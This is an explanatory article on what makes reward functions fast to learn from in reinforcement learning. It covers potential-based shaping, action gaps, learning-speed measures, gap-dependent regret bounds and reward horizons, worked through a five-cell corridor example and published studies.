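# What makes a reward function fast to learn from: action gaps, informativeness and horizon

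## Different rewards for the same behaviour, and how learning speed is measured

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, its environment changes, and a *reward function* supplies a number for what has just happened. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. The designer chooses the reward function with some behaviour in mind, and a great many reward functions make that same behaviour the best one available. The agent may learn the behaviour much faster with some of these reward functions than with others.

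A good reward function therefore has to be faithful, meaning that the intended behaviour still maximises it, and quick to learn from. Faithfulness has a fairly complete mathematical theory, with roots in the 1970s. There is no comparably complete theory of learning speed, partly because researchers measure it in several ways that can give conflicting results.

### A corridor with a goal at its end

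The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. A reward's weight is multiplied by γ for each step it lies in the future. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

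An agent moves through a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts in cell 1, and the goal is cell 5. It can move left or right, and both moves always work, except that moving left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. An episode (one attempt) ends when the agent enters the goal. The reward is 1 for entering the goal and 0 for every other step, and γ is 0.9. The *planning horizon*, how far ahead the agent looks, is 1/(1 − γ) as a rule of thumb, which is ten steps here.

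A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy here is to go right everywhere. Under it, cells 1 to 4 are worth 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, respectively; these are the *values* of the states. The *Q-value* Q(s,a) is the expected discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. In cell 4, going right has a Q-value of 1. Going left has a Q-value of 0.81, because the agent lands in cell 3, whose value of 0.9 is discounted by one step. The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, so going left in cell 4 has an advantage of −0.19. The *action gap* is the difference between the best and second-best Q-values, which is 0.19 in cell 4. In cell 1 it is only 0.073, because the prize is further away and going left into the wall wastes one step, while going left in cell 4 wastes two.

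The agent knows none of these numbers at first. Q-learning, perhaps the simplest algorithm for finding them, keeps a table with one guess per state and action and corrects one entry after every step. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes the rule as

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) )

where r is the reward, s′ is the state the agent has reached, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate. Suppose that the table starts at zero and α is 0.5. The first time the agent stumbles into the goal, the entry for going right in cell 4 rises to 0.5 and everything else stays at zero. If the agent then walks straight to the goal on its next trip, the entry for going right in cell 3 rises to 0.225. On straight trips the information moves back one cell at a time, and it reaches cell 1 only on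 the fourth.

### Scaling and shaping

Two reward functions are *policy-equivalent* if the same policies are optimal under both. The simplest way to turn a reward function into a policy-equivalent one is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. This multiplies all Q-values by that number, so their order doesn't change.

Adding rewards is riskier. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 attempt to teach an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but gave no penalty for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The same problem occurs in the corridor if every step to the right earns an extra 0.5. An agent in cell 4 then gets 1.5 for finishing but about 2.4 for moving back and forth between cells 3 and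 4 forever.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described additions that avoid this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for each move from s to s′ the term

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is *potential-based shaping*. To see why it is safe, follow any path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and add up the discounted shaping terms:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

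The γΦ(s₁) at the start cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) in the next bracket, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels against the bracket after that, and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. What remains is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). On an endless path the end term shrinks to nothing, as long as the potential is bounded. On a path that stops, it vanishes if the terminal state has potential zero. Shaping therefore changes the total along every path from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does on the way. Now average over the paths that begin with action a in state s and follow some policy afterwards:

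shaped Q(s,a) = original Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

The subtracted term does not depend on the action, so the best action, the advantages and the action gaps are all unchanged. As Klassen remarks, the identity holds for every policy, not just the optimal one, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

The condition on terminal states is easy to forget. If the corridor's goal has a potential of −10 and every other cell has a potential of 0, entering the goal gives a reward of 1 − 9 = −8, so the agent does best by never reaching it. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a potential the agent learns during training may not meet the condition unless the designer imposes it.

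The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) trace the transformation to work by Porteus in 1975. Ng and colleagues rediscovered it and added a partial converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any other term added to the reward can change the optimal policy in some environment.

### Rewards that keep only the optimal policy

That last clause leaves a large opening, since a designer often does know something about the environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the complete set of changes that keep the optimal policies of one given environment. A new reward R₂ belongs to the set if there is a function Ψ, one number per state, such that for every state and action

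E[ R₂(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action under the old reward. E stands for the average over possible next states, and Ψ acts as the value function of the new problem. One can read the condition as a recipe. Choose the state values freely, pay each right action just enough to make the two sides balance, and pay each wrong action less than that, by any amount. Scaling and shaping are the special cases in which those shortfalls keep their old proportions.

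Suppose Ψ is zero everywhere in the corridor, and the reward is 0 for a step right and −1 for a step left. Going right is still the only optimal policy, but the action gap is now 1 in every cell. The table compares this reward with some others. The goal has potential zero in every case.

| Reward function | How to get it from the goal reward | Value of cell 1 | Gap in cell 1 | Gap in cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
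| 1 at the goal | (the original) | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 10 at the goal | multiply by 10 | 7.29 | 0.73 | 1.90 |
| −1 for every step | multiply by 9, then shape with potential 10 in cells 1 to 4 | −3.44 | 0.66 | 1.71 |
| Goal reward plus helpful shaping | shape with each cell's own value as its potential | 0 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Goal reward plus misleading shaping | shape with potentials 4, 3, 2, 1 in cells 1 to 4 | −3.27 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
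| −1 for every step left | only the wider recipe gives this | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Scaling and shaping preserve the whole ranking of policies, while the wider recipe is only guaranteed to preserve which policies are optimal. Suppose that a step left carries a penalty of 1 in cells 1 to 3 but only 0.001 in cell 4. A policy that walks to cell 4 and then paces back and forth for ever loses about 0.004. A policy that errs a tenth of the time in the first three cells, but always reaches the goal, loses at least 0.1. The new reward therefore ranks the pacing policy higher, whereas the original reward ranks it lower. This matters for any agent that does not reach an optimal policy, and many practical algorithms are not guaranteed to reach one. Skalse and colleagues suggest for this reason that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking.

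### Equivalent rewards, unequal speed

The theorems so far don't address learning speed. They compare the Q-values an agent would hold after unlimited experience, while speed depends on the Q-values it holds along the way. The two shaped rewards in the table both satisfy the shaping theorem, but they affect early learning differently. When each cell's potential is its own value, a step right gives a reward of exactly 0, and a step left immediately gives a penalty equal to its full disadvantage, which is 0.19 in cell 4. An agent whose table starts at zero therefore learns to avoid the wrong action after trying it once. When the potentials fall towards the goal, an agent in cell 2 gets a reward of 0.6 for stepping left and a penalty of 1.2 for stepping right, so it first learns to prefer the wrong action and has to unlearn that preference before it can make progress.

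The goal reward and the step penalty are a less contrived pair, and scaling and shaping alone turn one into the other. With the goal reward and a table of zeros, the agent has no reason to prefer any move until it first reaches the goal, so it wanders at random, taking 20 steps on average in the five-cell corridor. The same random walk would take 3,540 steps on average in a 60-cell corridor, the length Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) used for their experiments in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*. They explain that with a penalty on every step, the agent steers away from actions it has already tried, which makes its search directed.

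In a survey of shaping terms that change during training, Bahrpeyma treats safety and benefit as separate problems. Shaping is safe when a solution to the shaped problem also solves the original one, and the conditions for this are well established. Bahrpeyma found only partial analyses of when shaping makes the problem easier, each tied to a particular construction.

Experimental results are also mixed. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell tested shaping in grid worlds where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move succeeded with probability 0.8. They used minus the estimated number of steps to the goal as the potential, and their abstract reports substantial reductions in learning time. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested shaping on a humanoid robot and found that potential-based terms converged only marginally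 faster than ordinary shaping terms. The clearer benefit was that they needed less careful tuning. Wiewiora cautions against using a poor potential, and course slides from Brown University (2024) add that it can waste exploration, though the harm is limited because the optimal policy stays the same.

### Four yardsticks

The total reward an agent collects, the usual measure in reinforcement learning, can't show whether agents learn faster from one reward than another. The same perfect walk down the corridor earns 7.29 under one reward in the table and −3.44 under another, and a designer could raise every learning curve by multiplying the rewards by ten. Sowerby and colleagues reject the measure because higher totals don't necessarily mean that a reward is better at encouraging the target behaviour. Two alternatives are to compare the agent's choices with the target policy, or to score every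 agent under the original reward, whichever reward it trained on. Bahrpeyma recommends using the original reward as the standard and reporting the shaped total separately where needed.

Sowerby and colleagues measure learning speed by counting *correct actions*, the steps out of T at which the action with the highest Q-value in the current state is the one the target policy prescribes. Dividing the count by T gives the proportion of correct actions. By this measure, randomly sampled policy-equivalent rewards differed significantly in learning speed. The measure does not depend on the scale of the reward, and exploratory moves do not lower the count because it uses the action the agent prefers rather than the one it takes. However, the measure requires the experimenter to know the target policy, counts trivial and disastrous errors equally, and covers only the states the agent visits.

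Another option is to count *episodes to a threshold*. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reports how many episodes an agent needs to reach a stated percentage of the total expected reward, computed with the original reward function. This is close to what practitioners care about, but the ranking can depend on the threshold. If one agent reaches 90 per cent after 100 episodes and stays there, while another reaches 90 per cent after 120 episodes and 99 per cent after 130, the first ranks higher at a threshold of 90 per cent and the second ranks higher at 95.

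Theorists mostly measure learning speed by sample complexity and regret. Both are based on an episode's shortfall, the difference between the best possible expected total reward and the expected total for the policy the agent followed. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) bases *sample complexity* on the number of episodes whose shortfall exceeds a tolerance ε. An algorithm is PAC ("probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, that number stays below a bound polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε and log(1/δ). *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) instead counts the episodes the algorithm needs before it can output a policy within ε of optimal. *Regret* is the sum of all the shortfalls so far. The tolerance is in units of reward, so multiplying a reward by ten makes the same ε ten times stricter, which is another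 reason to hold the scoring reward fixed.

Regret and the count of bad episodes can rank agents in opposite ways. An agent that falls short by 0.7 in each of its first ten episodes and then behaves perfectly has ten bad episodes at ε = 0.1 and a total regret of 7. An agent that always falls short by 0.05 has no bad episodes, but its regret passes 7 after 140 episodes and keeps growing. Dann and colleagues give the example of drug treatment, where regret cannot distinguish a few severe complications from many mild side effects. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee both expected regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes and a finite PAC bound at small ε, even if the only problems are choices between two slot machines. Their criterion, Uniform-PAC, bounds the number of bad episodes at every tolerance at once, which implies convergence to the optimum and a regret bound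 that holds with high probability.

The standard bounds have another weakness when used to compare reward functions. Steier gives the best achievable rate for a problem small enough to tabulate as SAH³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. This is a worst case over all problems of a given size, so replacing one reward with another in the same corridor doesn't change it. Other bounds depend on the particular problem and can be much smaller when a wide gap separates the optimal policy from its alternatives.

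## The case for making the best action stand out

While an agent is still learning, it has only estimates of the Q-values. It usually takes the *greedy* action, the one with the highest estimate. When the action gap is narrow, meaning the two best actions have nearly equal values, a small error can put them in the wrong order. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) argue that a wider gap limits the harm such errors do to the agent's choices. Sowerby and colleagues therefore advise designers to pick, among the reward functions that induce the target policy, one that makes the gap as wide as possible.

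Gaps can be very narrow in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces the table of Q-values. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 measurement by Wang and colleagues on the Atari game Seaquest. The trained agent's Q-values averaged 15, and its action gap averaged 0.04. In a state with these values, errors of just over 0.02 in opposite directions would reverse the order of the two best actions.

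### How much error a gap can absorb

Let g be the action gap in some state, a\* the best action and b any other action, so that Q(b) is at most Q(a\*) − g. Write Q̂ for the agent's estimates, and suppose that every estimate in the state is off by less than g/2. Then

Q̂(a\*) > Q(a\*) − g/2 ≥ Q(b) + g/2 > Q̂(b),

so a\* has the highest estimate and the greedy action is right. Nothing weaker than g/2 will do in general. If the estimate for a\* is too low by exactly g/2 and the runner-up's is too high by the same amount, the two are tied. In the five-cell corridor, errors below 0.095 are harmless in cell 4, where the gap is 0.19, but in cell 1 they have to stay below about 0.036.

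The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If every action's estimate in a state is too high by 5, the greedy action is still right, because the choice depends only on the differences between estimates.

To turn the gap into a number of samples, suppose that the agent estimates each Q-value by averaging n independent trials, whose totals all lie within a range of width B. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, puts the chance that such an average is off by ε or more at no more than 2 exp(−2nε²/B²). With ε = g/2 and A actions to estimate, the greedy action is right with probability at least 1 − δ once

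n ≥ (2B²/g²) ln(2A/δ).

Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of trials. Suppose the corridor were noisy, with totals anywhere between 0 and 1 but the same averages as before. For 95 per cent confidence, the agent would need 243 trials of each action in cell 4 and about 1,650 in cell 1. For much the same reason, a gap appears in the bound on the effective horizon, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan's measure of an environment's difficulty.

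### From one state to a whole problem

That calculation treats a state in isolation. In a real problem, the agent's mistakes in one state affect which states it visits next, and some states have much wider gaps than others. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the half-gap argument to this case to explain why practitioners often saw agents perform almost perfectly with Q-estimates that were still far from correct.

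Farahmand assumes that there are only two actions and that narrow gaps are rare. Formally, there are constants c > 0 and ζ ≥ 0 such that for every t > 0

P(0 < gap ≤ t) ≤ c t^ζ,

where the probability is over the states that the optimal policy visits in the long run. A large ζ means that very few of them have a gap near zero. Now let ε be the largest error in any Q-estimate. The greedy policy's expected loss, compared with the optimal policy, is then at most

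2^(1+ζ) · c · C · ε^(1+ζ).

The factor C, which must be finite, measures how much more often the learned policy could visit some states than the optimal policy does. The greedy policy can choose a wrong action only where the gap is at most 2ε, so each wrong choice loses at most 2ε. States with gaps this small make up at most c(2ε)^ζ of the optimal policy's visits. Multiplying these two quantities by C gives the bound.

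Without the assumption about gaps (ζ = 0), the bound shrinks in proportion to the error. With ζ = 1, halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. Farahmand illustrates the effect on a random walk along a chain of 500 states, with a discount factor of 0.95. After k rounds of computation, the error in the Q-values had shrunk roughly as 0.95^k and the loss roughly as 0.95^(1.85k). At those rates, a tenfold reduction takes about 45 rounds for the error and about 24 for the loss.

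The argument also makes very narrow gaps look less worrying, since a wrong choice between two nearly equal actions loses almost no reward. But that loss is measured in the reward the agent trained on. With the earlier penalty of only 0.001 for a step left in cell 4, for example, the agent could miss the goal forever while losing almost no reward. Farahmand leaves open how ζ depends on the reward function, which a designer would most like to know.

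*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) extends the argument to agents that learn state values with a neural network and choose actions using a predictive model. For these agents too, an error can change the greedy action only where the gap is at most twice the error. Kolomeytsev proves that the resulting exponent is the best possible by constructing a one-step problem that attains it.

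These results start from an error of a given size, and don't say how much experience the agent needs to get there. Regret bounds do. Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, consider problems with S states, episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Their learner, StrongEuler, builds a model of the environment and acts on deliberately optimistic Q-estimates, which lead it to try actions it knows little about. They give every suboptimal action its own gap, the value of the state minus the Q-value of that action under the optimal policy. After T steps in total, the expected regret is at most of the order of

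Σ (H³ / gap) · log T + N · (H³ / smallest gap) · log T,

plus a start-up cost that barely depends on the gaps. The sum runs over the suboptimal actions in all states, and N is the number of state-action pairs in which the action is optimal, typically about S. Each suboptimal action contributes 1/gap rather than 1/gap² because the learner needs about 1/gap² tries to rule the action out, and each try costs it only the gap. For large T this is far better than the worst-case guarantee, which grows with the square root of T.

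The sum is close to unavoidable. For any set of gaps up to H/8, Simchowitz and Jamieson construct a problem in which every algorithm with reasonable worst-case behaviour has regret at least on the order of Σ (H²/gap) · log T once T is large enough.

The term with the smallest gap is more surprising. The paper describes a two-step problem in which one state has a tiny gap and every other gap is at least 1/2. On this problem, the optimistic algorithms of the time had about S times as much regret from the tiny gap as they would if it mattered only in its own state, where S is the number of states. With 50 states and a smallest gap of 0.001, that is a factor of 50,000 instead of roughly 1,000, before constants and logarithms.

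Later work has extended these guarantees to other learners. *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (2025) proves logarithmic regret for a version of Q-learning that explores by random sampling and needs no advance knowledge of the gap. For environments described by d features in a linear model, *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) shows that for every algorithm there is some problem on which its expected regret over K episodes is at least of the order of dH³ log K divided by the smallest gap. *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (2025) points out that most such work defines a smallest gap over all states, actions and steps. Where that gap dominates the bound, a designer who takes the bound literally should widen the narrowest gap rather than the average one, and Sowerby and colleagues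 compute their rewards to do this.

### Wider gaps from the same reward

Bellemare and colleagues widened the action gaps without changing the reward. They start from an oddity in the ordinary Q-value, which they illustrate with an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Eating gives a reward of 1 but leads, half the time, to a bad state with no way out. Abstaining gives no reward but is slightly better in the long run. The Q-value of eating is the value of eating once and then abstaining forever, so it is only a small amount ε below the Q-value of abstaining. An agent whose estimates are off by ε might eat every time. The value of that policy is −ε/(1 − γ/2), or about −1.8ε at a discount factor γ of 0.9, which is lower than the Q-value of eating.

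When an action leaves the agent in the same state, the *consistent Bellman operator* computes the action's value as if the agent will repeat it rather than switch to the best action. In the cake problem, this increases the gap from ε to ε/(1 − γ/2), and abstaining is still optimal.

They also proved a more general result, in which the agent subtracts from an action's usual update target anything from zero up to α times the difference between the state's highest estimate and that action's estimate, with α below 1. If the agent can represent the Q-values exactly, repeated updates still lead to an optimal policy, and no gap ends up narrower than before. Subtracting the full amount every time gives *advantage learning*, an idea from Baird's 1999 thesis, which in the limit divides every gap by 1 − α. With α = 0.9, the gap in cell 4 of the corridor grows from 0.19 to 1.9 while the value of the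 cell stays at 1, whereas multiplying the reward by ten would raise both.

Advantage learning magnifies some errors along with the gap. For example, a fixed error in the agent's estimate of what a step left is worth grows by the same factor. The wider gap protects against errors that enter afterwards, such as when a network stores the Q-values imprecisely. Bellemare and colleagues leave open whether their operators are ever worse than the ordinary one at identifying the best action from limited data.

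In their main experiment, they replaced only the update rule of DQN (the deep Q-network, a standard agent for Atari games). They tuned α on five games and tested on 55 more. Of the 60 games, advantage learning scored significantly better than DQN on 37 and significantly worse on one. A variant that favours repeating the previous action scored significantly better on 35 and significantly worse on one. The median improvement in score was 8.4 per cent for advantage learning and 9.1 per cent for the variant.

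Bellemare and colleagues measured the action gaps in a single episode of Space Invaders, and both new rules produced much wider gaps than DQN. The rules' value estimates were also lower and more accurate. DQN tends to overestimate values because it takes the maximum over noisy estimates, and reducing that bias can improve scores by itself. The researchers suspect that the wider gaps reduced the overestimation, but the experiment can't separate the effect of wider gaps from that of lower bias.

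More recent studies have a similar problem. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) examines how often the greedy action changes as a deep agent updates its network. Advantage learning widened the gaps and substantially reduced these changes, as the theory predicts. The paper also considers churn a possible source of useful exploration, so a steadier policy may not always learn faster. *Mirror Descent Actor Critic via Bounded Advantage Learning* (2025) applies the same kind of update to actor-critic methods, which train a separate network to choose the actions.

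Nagarajan and colleagues changed the network instead of the update rule. Most of a Q-value is shared by all the actions in a state, so they added a final layer that adds a multiple of the outputs' mean to each output. With a multiple of 2, outputs of 3 and 1 become 7 and 5. The difference is still 2, but one update now moves the estimates for all actions together. Across 57 Atari games, DQN with this layer needed less than 40 per cent of the training time to match the best aggregate score of ordinary DQN.

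The layer also increased the *relative* action gap, the gap divided by the size of the average Q-value, in a large majority of the games. But it reduced overestimation in every game, and smaller Q-values raise the relative gap even if the gap itself stays the same. Nagarajan and colleagues say they have no mechanistic explanation for either effect.

### The units of the gap

The gap depends on the units of reward, which is the simplest objection to using it as a guide. Raising the corridor's goal reward from 1 to 10 raises the gap in cell 1 from 0.07 to 0.73, but it doesn't make Q-learning faster. If the table starts at zero, every entry is ten times what it would have been, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change and the agent makes the same moves. The errors grow tenfold along with the gap. In the formula for the number of trials, B and g are both multiplied by ten, so n stays the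 same.

In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) multiplied all the rewards in a 50-state chain by 100, and the agent's performance stayed roughly the same.

Scaling up the rewards also widens the gap, so it is natural to measure the gap relative to something else that scales with them. Sowerby and colleagues restrict rewards to between −1 and 1. Regret bounds give a reason to divide by the noise, since in a sharper version of Simchowitz and Jamieson's bound each action contributes H times the variance of its outcomes divided by its gap. *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025) also combines gaps with variances. If the noise has a fixed size, as it might when people enter the rewards by hand and are sometimes off by a point, larger rewards do help. They can also matter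 in deep reinforcement learning, where van Seijen and colleagues note that the scale of the values can affect optimisation considerably. However, that effect comes from how the optimiser sizes its steps, not from the wider gap.

Restricting the range of rewards doesn't settle whether larger action gaps speed up learning either. On their 60-state chain with a discount factor of 0.95, Sowerby and colleagues report gaps of about 0.0024 for a reward of 1 at the goal, 0.0485 for a penalty of 1 per step, and 0.0509 for both together. The agent learned much faster with the step penalty than with the goal reward. But the Q-values under the step penalty are 20 times those under the goal reward, minus 20, and those for the combination are 21 times, minus 20, so all three are scaled and shaped versions of one another. A goal reward of 20 would have the same gap as the step penalty, yet an agent whose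 Q-values start at zero would still wander at random until it found the goal.

### Shaping and the gap

Those two rewards differ by the constant that shaping adds, and shaping leaves every action gap unchanged. Yet the corridor's helpful and misleading potentials have opposite effects on early learning, which the gap alone cannot explain.

Shaping does change the relative gap, because it changes the average Q-value. In cell 1 the relative gap is about 0.1 under the original reward, 2 with the helpful potential and 0.02 with the misleading one, which ranks the three rewards correctly. In cell 4, however, the misleading potential also gives a relative gap of 2, even though an agent there gets an immediate reward of 0.8 for stepping left and 0 for finishing, and so begins by preferring the wrong action. Van Seijen and colleagues tested the relative gap on their chain by adding rewards that raised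 every Q-value by 100, which amounts to shaping with a constant potential of −100. The relative gaps became tiny, but performance again stayed roughly the same.

That seems to conflict with the results of Nagarajan and colleagues, who based their method on the idea that a large shared value slows learning. An important difference between the two experiments is how often each action was updated. Van Seijen and colleagues updated every action in every state equally often, so the estimates for all actions could rise towards 100 roughly together. An Atari agent updates only the actions it has tried, so the estimates for actions it tries more often rise sooner.

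The half-gap condition depends on both the gap and the error, and shaping changes the error. With the helpful potential, the true Q-values in cell 4 are 0 and −0.19, so a table of zeros is nearly right from the start. Under the original reward, they are 1 and 0.81. The theorem therefore still holds, but the gap is less useful to a designer, because two rewards with identical gaps can start the agent with very different errors.

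### Uneven gaps

Van Seijen and colleagues propose a different explanation for why agents often fail when the discount factor is low. The usual explanation was that a low discount factor makes the action gaps too small. They used a chain of states with a reward at the left end and a penalty at the right. The best policy is to go left everywhere, whatever the discount factor. They compared a table with a separate entry for every state to approximations in which groups of two, three or five neighbouring states shared parameters.

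The table worked well at every discount factor, so tiny gaps were not enough to cause failure. The approximations failed below a certain discount factor, which was higher for larger groups. Van Seijen and colleagues ruled out both the size of the gap and its relative size as the cause, and suggested that the approximations fail because gaps differ greatly in size between states.

In a simplified chain with no slipping and a single reward of 1, the right action has a Q-value of γ^(n−1) when the goal is n steps away, and the wrong action has γ^(n+1). The gap between them therefore shrinks by a factor of γ with every step away from the goal. Over 48 steps it falls by less than 40 per cent if γ is 0.99, but by more than 14 orders of magnitude if γ is 0.5. An approximation trained to minimise squared error may have errors of similar size everywhere, so an error that is negligible near the goal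 can hide which action is better far from it. Van Seijen and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation that needs further experiments. They measure unevenness by the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm of the gap across states. Multiplying the rewards shifts every logarithm by the same amount and shaping leaves them unchanged, so neither affects this measure, which is consistent with the two null results.

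Their remedy is to learn the logarithm of the Q-value in place of the Q-value itself. The mapping is

f(x) = c ln(x + γ^k) + d,

where c and d only stretch and shift the result. In the simplified chain, the logarithms of the two Q-values differ by 2 ln(1/γ) however far away the goal is, which is about 1.39 at γ = 0.5. The term γ^k keeps the logarithm of zero finite. It also sets a limit of about k steps, beyond which the agent can no longer tell a distant reward from none.

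When outcomes are random, the average of their logarithms is lower than the logarithm of their average, so an agent that averaged only logarithms would underestimate action values. To prevent this, the method does part of the averaging on the ordinary scale before it takes the logarithm. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so the agent learns rewards and penalties separately and subtracts the penalties from the rewards when it chooses an action. Van Seijen and colleagues prove that the method converges to the correct Q-values.

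On the chain, the logarithmic method removed the failures at low discount factors. The agent performed well even though the gaps in the part that handles penalties were still uneven, which is a weaker fit for the explanation. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that avoiding a penalty is usually a short-range problem, so distant gaps matter less there.

They then built the method into DQN and compared the new agent with ordinary DQN on 55 Atari games. In tuning runs on six of the games, the best discount factor was 0.96 for the new agent and 0.99 for ordinary DQN. The new agent performed strongly at 0.96, but they doubt that the lower discount factor fully explains this, and values such as 0.5 and 0.1 brought no improvement. The chain task is therefore better evidence that uneven gaps hurt learning than the Atari results are.

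All of this changes the learner without changing the reward. A designer could also even out the action gaps by changing the reward, though not by scaling or shaping it. In the corridor, the reward of −1 for every step to the left gives a gap of exactly 1 in every cell and stays within the range from −1 to 1. Van Seijen and colleagues didn't test rewards of this kind, so their results don't show whether this approach would help an agent as much as the logarithm did.

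## The case for making the right choice visible within a few steps

An agent that starts in cell 1 of the corridor makes at least four moves before it gets any reward. If some of those moves were wrong, the reward at the end doesn't show which. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such delays are a major reason learning is slow. The later a reward arrives after an action, the more decisions come between them, and the weaker the reward is as evidence about that action. On this view, a good reward function lets an agent choose well even when it looks only a few steps ahead.

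### The reward horizon

Laud and DeJong turn this idea into a number, the *reward horizon*. Take any state that the optimal policy can visit, and consider only the H steps that follow it. The reward function has a reward horizon of H if two conditions hold for every such state:

1. Solving the H-step problem also gives the best first action for the full problem, apart from a small allowed chance of failure.
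2. The best H-step policy is easy to tell apart from its competitors. The *variance-mean ratio* compares the spread of two policies' total rewards with the difference between their averages, and it has to stay below some bound.

The second condition limits how many trials the learner needs. If two policies have average totals μ₁ and μ₂, with variances σ₁² and σ₂², the learner picks the better one with probability 1 − δ after about

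n = z² (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (μ₁ − μ₂)²

trials of each, where z is about 1.64 for δ = 0.05. With variances of 0.25 and averages that differ by 0.1, that is about 135 trials. The difference in averages plays the part that the action gap had in the earlier formula for the number of trials.

The corridor has no noise, so its reward horizon is the number of steps an agent must look ahead to find the best move in every cell.

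| Reward function | Reward horizon | Gap in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | 4 | 0.07 |
| −1 for every step | 5 | 0.66 |
| Goal reward plus helpful shaping | 1 | 0.07 |
| Goal reward plus misleading shaping | 17 | 0.07 |
| −1 for every step left | 1 | 1 |

With the goal reward, every three-step path from cell 1 earns nothing, because the goal is at least four steps away. With the step penalty, every path receives the same penalties for the first four steps, and paths differ only from the fifth step, when an agent that went straight to the goal is no longer penalized.

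The two shaped rewards have the same action gaps but very different reward horizons. When a path is cut off after H steps, its return still includes the last term of the telescoping sum, γᴴΦ(s_H). Under the misleading potential, an agent that ends up in cell 1 gets 4 × 0.9ᴴ, which stays above the 0.729 it would get for walking to the goal until H reaches 17. The reward horizon, unlike the action gap, therefore explains why one potential helps and the other hurts.

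The reward horizon does not explain why a step penalty works better than a goal reward, since the penalty has the longer horizon. The penalty improves the agent's search before it has seen the goal, and the reward horizon does not account for that.

### What a long reward horizon costs

Laud and DeJong built a simple learner, HORIZON_LEARN, that must be given H in advance. When it reaches a state with no settled action, it tries H-step policies from there. Once it has tried each policy often enough, it settles on the first action of the one with the highest average and marks the state as known. In a known state it takes the settled action, and so follows the best route to states it has yet to learn. It stops after enough consecutive episodes that visit only known states.

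The number of policies a learner has to compare grows exponentially with the reward horizon, H. In a maze of 10,000 cells with four possible moves in each and a single best route of 200 steps, a learner with a reward horizon of 1 compares 4 options in each cell on the route. With a reward horizon of 5 it compares 1,024, and with 10 it compares about a million. For environments in which each action has up to k possible outcomes, Laud and DeJong count kᴴ⁻¹Aᴴ policies, where A is the number of actions. That is too low for long horizons, because a policy needs an action for every state the learner might reach. With two actions, two outcomes and three steps, there can be 128 policies, while their formula gives 32. When outcomes are random, a learner with a long reward horizon therefore has even more policies to compare than their bound implies.

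The bound depends on the size of the *critical region*, the states that the optimal policy can visit, and the total number of states doesn't appear in it. In the maze, the critical region is the 200 or so cells on the route. The bound grows only slightly faster than the size of this region. It also grows with the square of the episode length, and in inverse proportion to the chance of reaching the region's least accessible state. The size of the environment can still affect the bound through this last factor, since a learner may rarely reach some states of a large maze.

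### A walking robot

HORIZON_LEARN benefits from a short reward horizon by design. To see whether an ordinary learner would benefit too, Laud and DeJong trained Q-learning agents to make a simulated two-legged robot walk as far as possible in a fixed time of about 30 actions. They took a shaping reward that had worked well in earlier research and varied how often the agent received it, either after every action or as an average after every 5 or 15 actions. They ran each version ten times and recorded when the average distance first reached 11 metres.

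| Shaping reward | Episodes until the average reached 11 m |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| Every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| Every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

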